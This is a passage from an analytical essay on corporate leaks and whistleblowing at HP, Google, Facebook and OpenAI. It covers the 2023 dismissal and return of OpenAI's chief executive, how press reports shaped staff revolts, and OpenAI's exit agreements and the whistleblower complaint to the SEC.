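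The investigators found the right man. But unless Dunn was right about CSC, the hunt for the source harmed HP far more than the leaks did, and Perkins's quiet warning would have avoided most of that harm. California charged Dunn with four felonies in October 2006, but a judge dismissed the charges the following March. It remains unclear how much she understood about the investigators' methods.

### Google

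Google won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, in September 2017. Google's sales team saw Maven as a route to much larger military contracts. The Pentagon paid Google through another company and agreed not to name Google without permission, and Google did not announce the work itself. In emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a sales executive, Aileen Black, predicted that the news would get out anyway and asked whether it would be better to release it on Google's terms. A colleague, the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, worried about how the press would treat a story about AI weapons.

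Many employees didn't want Google to do military work at all. In late February 2018, someone described the company's Pentagon drone project on an internal mailing list, and sources told Gizmodo about the resulting argument. Conger and Cameron reported it the next week in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google said it was only supplying open-source software for "non-offensive uses". About a dozen people resigned over the following months, and nearly 4,000 signed a petition to cancel the contract, according to Gizmodo (2018).

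Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The leaked emails put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and mentioned $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the larger figure to be Google's expected revenue. But Black wrote that "spend is budgeted at" that amount, which could mean the Pentagon's budget for the whole of Maven, since Google was getting only part of the initial deal. Even $15 million was well above the figure Greene had given staff.

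The emails appeared on 31 May. The next day Greene announced that Google would finish the work in March 2019 and not renew the contract, though The Intercept (2018) reported that she did not promise to refuse other military work. She cited the backlash as the reason, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018). The emails came too late to explain much of the decision, which followed three months of resignations and petitions. A week later Google published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit those principles.

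The public would have learned little by waiting for an official release. According to The Intercept (2019), the Pentagon exempted all 5,000 pages of documents about Google's part in Maven from freedom-of-information law.

The second dispute began on 1 August 2018, when The Intercept published leaked plans for Dragonfly, a search app for China that would block results about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Google had left the Chinese market in 2010, and executives wanted to return. Most employees learned of the project from the article, and by mid-August about 1,400 had signed a letter asking to be told what they were building, as Conger and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google employees demand transparency over secret work on censored search engine*. At a staff meeting that week, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google was "not close" to launching a search product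 in China. He and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin stopped answering questions about Dragonfly when they saw their answers appearing on Twitter. BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Quitting Over The Company's Secretive China Search Project* reports that the letter had more than 1,700 signatures by September and describes a list of seven people who had resigned. It also reports that Google banned employees from streaming staff meetings on personal computers.

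Pichai's assurance contradicted Google's head of search, who had told staff in private that the company aimed to launch between January and April 2019. Gallagher (2018) reported the discrepancy in *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China*.

The organisers of the August letter had tried to keep the argument inside the company because they thought managers would be more willing to negotiate without press attention. By November they had lost patience, and eleven employees published an open letter under their own names. By the next day 445 had signed it, according to The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018).

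Objections from Google's privacy staff, rather than signatures, may have stopped Dragonfly. The project's engineers had been studying searches that people in China made on 265.com, a website Google owned. The privacy staff were supposed to review such uses of data, but they learned of this one from a news article in August. They confronted the executives in charge, who eventually told the engineers to stop using the data, and without it the work stalled. This account comes from two anonymous sources in The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), and the outlet had an interest in showing that its reporting had mattered. If the sources were right, the leak worked mainly by informing people who already had the authority to object. In July 2019 a Google vice-president told the Senate that the company had "terminated" the project, according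 to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019).

Google then made such campaigns harder to organise. In 2019 it tightened its rules on which internal documents employees could open. That November it cut its weekly staff meetings to one a month, and Pichai complained that people kept leaking what was said there. Later that month Google dismissed four employees active in protests, and a fifth in December. Google said the four had searched for and shared documents outside their jobs, while they said the company was punishing them for organising. Their protests had mostly concerned other matters, such as Google's work for the US border agency, so the dismissals can't simply be counted as revenge for Maven or Dragonfly. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise,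 issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally dismissing two of the five.

The victory over Maven didn't last. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that news of the likely deal leaked and nearly 600 employees, later about a thousand, signed a letter against it, but Google went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought that layoffs had weakened the staff's position. Both explanations are plausible, but the protest may also have failed because several competitors had already accepted similar terms, so Google no longer stood out.

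### Facebook

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on election misinformation. In December 2020 the company broke up its civic integrity group, which included her team. She concluded that Facebook would not fix problems its own researchers had identified unless someone outside forced it to. Before she left in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion, much of it open to a large part of the workforce.

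A nonprofit, Whistleblower Aid, helped Haugen file at least eight complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors about what it knew. She also gave documents to Congress and to Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. The newspaper began publishing its Facebook Files series on 13 September 2021. On 3 October Haugen identified herself on the television programme *60 Minutes*, and two days later she testified before a Senate subcommittee. Other news organisations then obtained redacted copies of the documents she had given Congress and wrote their own stories.

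The articles described, among other things, a programme that exempted celebrities and politicians from some of Facebook's rules. Facebook most strongly disputed the coverage of its research on teenage girls and Instagram, which it owned. A spokesperson said that Haugen had worked at the company for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. The company's more substantial objection was that the *Journal* had quoted the research selectively. To support this objection, it published two of the research presentations with its own notes on 29 September. The *Journal* published six internal documents the same day.

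One slide that the *Journal* had quoted read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The published slides show that the figure covered only girls who said they had such issues, so Facebook was right that it did not mean a third of all girls. But Facebook's own researchers had written the slide, and the *Journal* had also quoted another slide that made the condition clear. The *Journal* also wrote that, among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied that this came to about 1% of everyone surveyed. Both can be true, because the *Journal*'s percentages covered only the teenagers who reported such thoughts.

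Facebook also pointed out that the survey had asked about twelve problems. On eleven of them, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. The slides confirm this, but the *Journal*'s headline, which called Instagram "toxic" for teenage girls, did not reflect it. The one exception was body image, which was the article's main subject.

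All these numbers come from teenagers' own opinions about what was affecting them. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg argued in the *New York Times* that October that such answers couldn't establish whether Instagram harmed girls. So Facebook had a good case against the headline, but a weaker one against Haugen's central claim that its researchers had warned of harm to some users while the company kept the findings to itself. Facebook also had the rest of the research and could have released more than two presentations if the full record was reassuring.

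Instagram paused work on a version for children on 27 September 2021, before Haugen had revealed her name. In May, 44 attorneys general had already asked it to drop the plan. State attorneys general opened an investigation that November, and in October 2023 more than 40 states sued the company, by then renamed Meta, over harm to young users. In the three years after her testimony, however, Congress passed no law on children's use of social media, and the SEC announced no penalty based on her complaints.

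Later witnesses have supported Haugen's claim that Facebook knew more than it said, though they haven't settled the argument about body image. On the day she testified, Arturo Béjar, a consultant to Instagram and former Facebook engineering director, wrote to senior executives about a user survey. About one in eight respondents under 16 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous week. Béjar made this public in 2023 and testified to the Senate.

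### How the cases differ

Keyworth had a vote on HP's board and could raise any disagreement over strategy with the people who set it. Nothing suggests that the CNET article changed their minds. The search for him was also awkward because Dunn answered to the board whose members her investigators were spying on.

Google's employees had no vote, but they could leave, and in 2018 Google was anxious to keep its engineers. They learned from the leaks what the company was doing and that managers had played it down. The petitions then showed managers how many people objected, which an anonymous source could not have done. Without the petitions, Maven might have brought Google only brief bad press. The same tactic achieved little in 2026, when Google was less worried about losing people. Frontier labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, so their staff may be in a position closer to that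 of Google's engineers in 2018, at least for now.

Haugen had left Facebook by the time the articles appeared, and no colleagues were campaigning with her. She needed to persuade regulators and legislators who had no reason to take her word, so she brought documents. Readers could use them to check Facebook's rebuttal and to correct the newspaper she had worked with. CNET's readers in 2006 had no such documents. Giving her name let senators question her, but it also let Facebook belittle her experience.

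Google and Facebook both let ordinary employees read widely about other teams' work, and both restricted this access after the leaks. In October 2021 Facebook closed some internal discussion groups on safety to most of its staff. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, warned that month that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it was safer not to look. In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that after Haugen's disclosures the company's lawyers began to restrict and suppress research on children's safety in virtual reality. If he is right, future whistleblowers at Meta will have less research to disclose. Meta denied his account and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that part of the business since 2022.

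## How press reports shaped the fight over OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By late the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Staff and investors had no vote, but the directors gave way after almost every employee threatened to resign. While that threat was building, reporters heard mostly from people who wanted Altman back.

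OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time. Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, all worked at OpenAI. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a former technology executive; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no board seat.

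### Sutskever's memos

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, later sued the company. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. He saw a chance only after several directors had left and most of the rest were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He discussed his concerns with the three outside directors, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

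On the first page of a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying persistently, undermining executives and setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he was "worried that those memos will somehow leak". He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

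The New Yorker examined the memos for an April 2026 investigation and put their length at about 70 pages. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, that figure covers the material on both Altman and Brockman, while the 52 pages were about Altman alone. The Brockman memo probably accounts for the difference, though nobody involved seems to have confirmed this.

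On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, an account of the evidence in Musk's lawsuit. Nothing had leaked, and the decision surprised Altman.

### Five days of reports

The board announced on Friday that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman, whom the directors had also removed from the board, resigned within hours. He then published his own account of the dismissal, in which he wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). He used his own name, so readers could see whose side he was on. None of the directors offered a competing account, and people on social media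 invented their own explanations.

On Saturday morning the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board had led to the dismissal, which was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Axios published the full text in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023), and Reuters also saw a copy, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO's ouster was over "breakdown of communications," not "malfeasance"* (2023).

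Lightcap must have known that a memo to hundreds of people would probably reach reporters. He had the authority to write to staff, but it is unclear whether the directors had approved his wording, so the disclosure was close to what Pozen calls a pleak. The memo helped Altman a great deal. Many people had assumed that a board would dismiss a famous chief executive so abruptly only if it had uncovered something terrible. After reading the memo, employees and investors could support him with less fear of later revelations.

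The same day, three anonymous sources told the *New York Times* that Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company to investors, according to Oreskovic (2023) in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. The report was useful to Altman's side because OpenAI's staff could infer from it that they would have somewhere to go, and its investors that they might soon own part of a company with no employees.

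Investors were also talking to reporters. Anonymous sources told Forbes that some investors hoped to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding the computing power OpenAI needed. Forbes called this a "counter-coup" in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Investors Plot Last-Minute Push With Microsoft To Reinstate Sam Altman*. Mollman (2023) noted in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* that Bloomberg's sources named Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global among those working to bring Altman back. One leading investor expected the board to be gone by the end of the weekend, according to Unique Tokens' *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO*.

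The Verge then published the report that did most to make the board look beaten, *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023). It attributes the news that talks were under way to several people, but attributes two stronger claims to "a source close to Altman": that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and then wavered, and that they had missed a 5 p.m. deadline by which many employees had planned to quit. OpenAI's spokesperson did not respond to questions about the talks.

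That night the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company was "optimistic" about Altman's return, and his message leaked to The Information. Employees posted heart emojis on X in support of Altman. In The Verge's *It's the endgame for Sam Altman's potential return to OpenAI* (2023), a source close to Altman said that the hearts were meant to show how many people would follow him to a new company, and that Altman had set a second deadline, for 5 p.m. on Sunday.

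By Sunday, Bloomberg had a similar story from more sources. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reported that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but were refusing to do so officially. The executives pressing them to resign included Murati, Kwon and Lightcap. The article also mentioned the directors' worries about safety, but most of its detail about the talks favoured Altman.

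The second deadline also passed. The directors then made a longer statement standing by their decision and complaining of Altman's "lack of transparency", but they still gave no examples. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch.

The conflict moved into the open on Monday, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. Employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned, and the journalist Kara Swisher posted it on X. More than 500 of about 700 employees had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it. Later counts range from just over 700 to more than 750, out of about 770. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews,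 2023) cites anonymous sources who said that afternoon that investors were still considering a lawsuit.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reports that Altman would return under a board of D'Angelo, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and software executive Bret Taylor, who would chair it. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave. The negotiations had begun on Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023), so The Verge had been right that the two sides were talking. On Wednesday, after the deal had been reached, Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a project called Q*.

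### How a report can start a revolt

Employees who thought the board was wrong still took a risk by threatening to leave. If only a handful did, the board could let them go, and they would lose their jobs and perhaps a lot of money. But the board could not let nearly everyone go and still have a company to run. Each employee's willingness to make the threat therefore depended on how many others they expected to join.

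The sociologist Mark Granovetter described situations like this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have acted, and that number is the person's threshold. He imagined a crowd of 100 people, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person, even though the crowd's attitudes would be almost identical.

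Suppose ten employees are deciding whether to sign a letter, and the numbers of signatures they need to see before signing are 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first three sign in turn. The next two each need four signatures but see only three, so the letter stalls. A manager reading it would conclude that seven out of ten employees supported the board, or at least didn't mind.

Now suppose a newspaper quotes an unnamed source who says that more employees are about to sign. The fourth employee believes it and counts one extra person as committed, which makes four, so she signs. There are now four real signatures, which is enough for the fifth employee to sign. That gives the sixth the five she needs, and so on until all ten have signed. The source may have been bluffing, and perhaps nobody else was about to sign when the article came out, but the other employees signed because the claim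 was published.

Small changes can alter the outcome. If the fourth and fifth employees had each needed five signatures before signing, a report that convinced them of only one additional signatory would have had no effect. A press report can tip a group that is already close to revolt, but it has little effect on a contented group.

Granovetter's model leaves out what economists call common knowledge, which makes public reports more powerful than private ones. Suppose each of the ten employees will sign the letter only if they expect at least five others to sign. Nobody goes first, so nobody signs. A confidential call to each employee might tell them that their colleagues are unhappy too, but each would still wonder whether the others had received the same call. If all ten read the same article, and each knows that the others have read it, their unhappiness becomes common knowledge and they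 can expect one another to sign.

The hearts at OpenAI worked in roughly this way. Posting one took little effort, but everyone could see who had done it, and the source who explained the hearts to The Verge told outsiders how to interpret their number. Signing the letter was a more serious commitment because people put their names to it. As more people signed, being one of the few who hadn't became riskier.

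The newspapers' contribution is harder to measure. Most employees could follow their colleagues on X or in internal messages without a reporter's help. Microsoft's job offer lowered the risk of signing the letter for everyone. Staff were also about to sell some of their shares to investors, a sale that was in doubt without Altman. The *Washington Post* found that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign, according to *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart* in Disconnect. Staff had so many reasons to sign that the letter might well have succeeded even if no newspaper had covered the weekend.

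The reports may have had more effect on people outside the building. An investor who read that other investors were preparing to sue had less reason to hold back. A director who read that the board had agreed to resign might have wondered whether a colleague was weakening. Murati saw how much a single defection could matter. On Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to having the board resign. When he asked whether it was real this time, she replied that Sutskever had signed the petition.

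### Why the directors said so little

The directors had reason to keep their plans secret before the dismissal. Toner later said that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had known. That reason no longer applied once they fired him on Friday, but they stayed almost silent for another four days.

The directors said little in public, partly for legal reasons. The *New York Times* reported in December 2023 that an outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said, and people familiar with their thinking told the *New Yorker* that the directors felt bound by confidentiality. A detailed public accusation that Altman had lied would also have invited a lawsuit from him, when investors were already threatening to sue. Some former employees might have backed the directors up, but they had signed exit agreements that discouraged criticism of OpenAI.

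The directors also had sources to protect. Senior managers had come to them with complaints about Altman, and several employees had told them they feared retaliation, according to the *Washington Post*. Keach Hagey wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that the directors felt unable to reveal Murati's part in the episode. They had counted on her to calm the staff, but she was helping to lead the campaign against them, and they couldn't explain why that was strange without exposing her.

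Murati could have explained it herself. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati can reasonably reply that criticizing Altman did not mean she wanted the board to dismiss him. She had sent him a written list of criticisms in September 2022, so she had not hidden her views from him, and she testified that her concerns were entirely about management. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

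The directors may also have stayed silent because their written evidence was vulnerable, a reason they had less cause to mention. Sutskever had written in a memo that Altman lost an earlier job, as head of the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. He also hadn't spoken to Kwon about an incident in which Kwon played a central part. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. If the directors had published the memo that weekend, Lightcap and Kwon, who both wanted Altman back, could have quickly disputed parts of it.

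Even so, the directors could have said more without exposing anyone. On a podcast in 2024, Toner gave examples from the board's own experience, which Marcus transcribed in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. She said the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Neither example depended on information from Murati or a frightened employee. A lawyer might still have objected, but one or two such examples on the Saturday would have given staff something to weigh against Lightcap's memo.

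The board's silence hurt it most on Monday, November 20, when employees complained in their letter that it had never given them any written evidence for its allegations. The complaint was accurate, but Ilya Sutskever, who signed the letter, had written 52 pages of such evidence, and Mira Murati, the first signatory, had supplied most of the screenshots.

### Whether journalists carried Altman's account

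The sharpest criticism of the coverage concerns Swisher, who posted scoops on X throughout the weekend. Disconnect argues that she spread Altman's preferred version of events, in which rivals who feared AI had staged a coup without a legitimate reason. She called the board incompetent on CNN and argued that it should resign. She wrote in her memoir that she had known and liked Altman since 2005, and he later interviewed her at an event to promote the book. Marcus, an AI researcher who had defended the board, thinks she should have disclosed the friendship and left the story to others. He is not a neutral judge, since he also complains that she blocked him on X.

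None of this shows that Swisher took instructions from Altman or published anything she knew to be false. The letter she posted was genuine, and she stated her views openly, so readers could take them into account. But she was wrong to treat the board's failure to explain itself as a sign that it had no explanation. Reporters should be especially wary of that inference when they have good sources on one side and none on the other.

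The case against the other reporters is weaker. They were covering a negotiation that changed by the hour, and only one side would talk to them. They could wait for the directors, perhaps for weeks, or print what they had and make clear where it came from. The Verge printed what it had, and by writing "a source close to Altman" it gave readers about as much warning as it could without naming the person. It also explained that the directors held no shares in OpenAI and had a duty to its mission rather than to investors.

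Reporters did pursue the board's reasons once people would discuss them. The *Washington Post* published some of the directors' complaints about Altman the day after the deal, and fuller accounts followed in December. Marcus himself credits the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, The Information and others with digging deeper than Swisher did.

The press reports probably looked better confirmed than they were because there were so many of them. By Sunday, several outlets had described the investors' campaign to bring Altman back or a board on the verge of resigning, each citing people familiar with the matter. Those people were mostly investors, executives and friends of Altman who were in constant touch with one another, so several articles may in effect have relied on the same source.

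### Which claims held up

Musk's case against OpenAI reached trial in the spring of 2026, and the exhibits included many of the private messages from that weekend. Trial evidence is also selective, since each side's lawyers choose what to show the jury, but witnesses risk prosecution if they lie, and the other side can question them. Sutskever testified that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and he held a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. These interests gave him a reason to avoid hurting OpenAI, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible.

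Most of the reports about the bargaining were accurate. Taylor joined the new board, as Bloomberg's sources had predicted. Altman's texts to Murati confirm that he and Nadella were negotiating with D'Angelo together and had rejected one of D'Angelo's proposals. The Information reported on the Monday that the board had approached Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever later confirmed brief talks, though he didn't know which side had made contact first.

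The claim that the directors had agreed in principle to resign is harder to judge. On Sunday, after Murati told Altman that the board was determined to keep him out, he asked her why it had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". So he seems to have believed that an agreement was close, and the person who spoke to The Verge may have believed it too, but the directors may have promised less than he understood. The staff stayed when the Saturday and Sunday deadlines passed, and the threat of mass resignation became believable only when people put their names to it.

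Lightcap's denial was partly right. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Shear, whom the old board had appointed, had also said publicly that a specific disagreement about safety was not the reason.

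But Lightcap went too far in ruling out anything related to safety practices. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board, and that she did not believe him, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The incident was in Sutskever's memo, so the directors knew of the allegation when they voted. Their concern was that they couldn't rely on what Altman told people about safety checks; they don't seem to have thought that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

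That weekend, many reporters misleadingly described a conflict between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared the technology. The disagreement over speed was real, but it was not the directors' main reason for dismissing Altman. Sutskever mainly accused Altman of lying and divisive management, and Toner testified about deceit and Altman's resistance to the board's oversight. The simpler story suited Altman, because readers could disagree with the directors about the future of AI without asking whether he had misled the board.

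At Microsoft, Scott emailed Frank Shaw, the head of communications, early on the Sunday with an explanation of Altman's dismissal that began with Sutskever's growing disagreements with him. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces the opening of the email. A head of communications would need such an explanation whether or not he meant to brief reporters, so the email doesn't show that Microsoft planted the story.

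Reports that Sutskever had led the dismissal were also incomplete. His lawyer told the *New York Times* in March 2024 that he had not approached the board about Altman. Toner contradicted this in her testimony, saying the process began partly when Sutskever came to her with his concerns (Fortune, 2026). But Murati had supplied most of the evidence, and Toner testified that both Murati and Sutskever had strengthened doubts the directors already had. Reporters did not learn of Murati's role until months later. If somebody had leaked it on the Saturday, the staff would have known that the most senior executive campaigning for Altman had helped make the case against him, and her signature at the top of the letter might have persuaded fewer people.

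The employees' letter said the directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission", a damaging claim that was accurate but lacked context. Sutskever confirmed that Toner had said something like this, and even more directly. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that she had been answering a lawyer who claimed the directors would breach their legal duties if OpenAI collapsed. Her statement was defensible as an argument about the duties of a nonprofit's directors, but employees who might lose their jobs and savings were unlikely to read it that way.

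Leaks that favoured the old board became common after it had lost, and they have held up fairly well. In December 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sutskever had given directors about 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. His deposition confirmed that he had written a long list of complaints, but not that each was true. Other claims remain disputed. People familiar with the board's discussions said Altman had told some directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. They said McCauley rejected this description of her view. OpenAI replied that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection", according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

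The New Yorker's investigation in April 2026, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on the memos and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to run Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Because Amodei wrote his notes while he still worked at OpenAI, they are better evidence than anything he might say now as the head of a competitor. Together with the memos, they show that senior people had distrusted Altman for years and that the directors hadn't suddenly invented their complaint.

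They don't prove each incident, however, and parts of Sutskever's memo rest on what Murati told him. He testified that he had fully believed her at the time. When asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, he said that such knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". As far as Sutskever knew, the directors did not interview the other people he had named as witnesses before they dismissed Altman.

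## Leaks that exposed safety and employment practices

The press reports during Altman's dismissal were about who should run OpenAI. In May 2024, former employees gave a reporter documents on a narrower subject, the papers OpenAI asked people to sign when they left. Within a week, the company had promised to change those papers. Later disclosures about safety work at OpenAI and chatbots at Meta had more mixed results.

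### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. The units vested, or became the employee's own, after a set period of work. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that employees who left could lose even their vested units unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. According to the passage of her article that Willison (2024) quotes, the ban lasted for life, and admitting that the agreement existed would violate it.

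The secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders had heard so little about the agreement, since people who had signed it couldn't say why they were silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, could talk because he had refused to sign. He expected to lose his units, which he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they signed. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

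On 22 May Vox published some of the documents. Under a separation letter, departing employees with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement, according to the extract from Vox in mhlakhani (2024). A contract usually requires each side to give the other something, but OpenAI was offering people only the equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

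Altman's signature was on another document, dated 10 April 2023, which set up the holding company for employees' equity. Piper, quoted in Business Insider, called the powers it gave OpenAI "near-arbitrary". OpenAI could take back a former employee's units or block their sale. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees only seven days to sign long, complicated papers, which left little time to find a lawyer.

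The signatures don't show what each executive knew. A chief executive signs many long legal documents and may not read them closely, so Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* goes a little far in suggesting that Altman did know. Kwon's position is weaker because the threat in his letter was in plain English. He wrote in a message to staff, which also leaked to Vox, that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted. So even by his account, OpenAI knew about the clause for some weeks before Vox's article, and apparently had not warned the people affected.

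OpenAI then told Vox that it was contacting former employees to confirm that it would not cancel their vested equity and to release them from the ban on criticism. The release did not cover agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI still controlled sales of the equity. Its shares did not trade on an exchange, so employees could normally sell their units only in sales that the company organised, and it could exclude former employees. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI had agreed to let current and former employees take part on the same terms.

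The change seems to have lasted. Altman repeated in August 2024 that OpenAI had cancelled the terms, and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 publicly criticised the company within days. Their criticism doesn't show what OpenAI asked them to sign, but it would have been very expensive for them under the old agreement.

OpenAI had several reasons to act quickly. It could replace the papers without delaying a product or giving up much money. Every current employee would leave one day, so even those with no interest in safety had reason to care. The threat could keep people quiet even though OpenAI had never enforced the clause. Vox's sources had chosen which documents to hand over, but no other document in OpenAI's files would have made the sentence about the 60 days harmless.

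### The complaint to the securities regulator

The new terms left open whether the old ones had been legal. On 1 July 2024, a letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, to investigate, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers, who had recently filed a formal complaint, said OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive SEC whistleblower rewards.

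The SEC bars companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to it. In 2023 it fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 because the company's separation agreements required departing employees to give up rewards for reporting to the SEC. A fine of that size would have been negligible for OpenAI, but a finding that it had illegally silenced its staff would have been embarrassing.

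The whistleblowers used an official channel, but the letter soon reached the press. The Washington Post (2024) obtained it exclusively and published an article on 13 July. KKC, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, issued a press release with the same date, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The letter had also gone to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, and someone later shared it with another outlet, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). The leak seems to have been deliberate, intended to make the public and Congress put pressure on the regulator.

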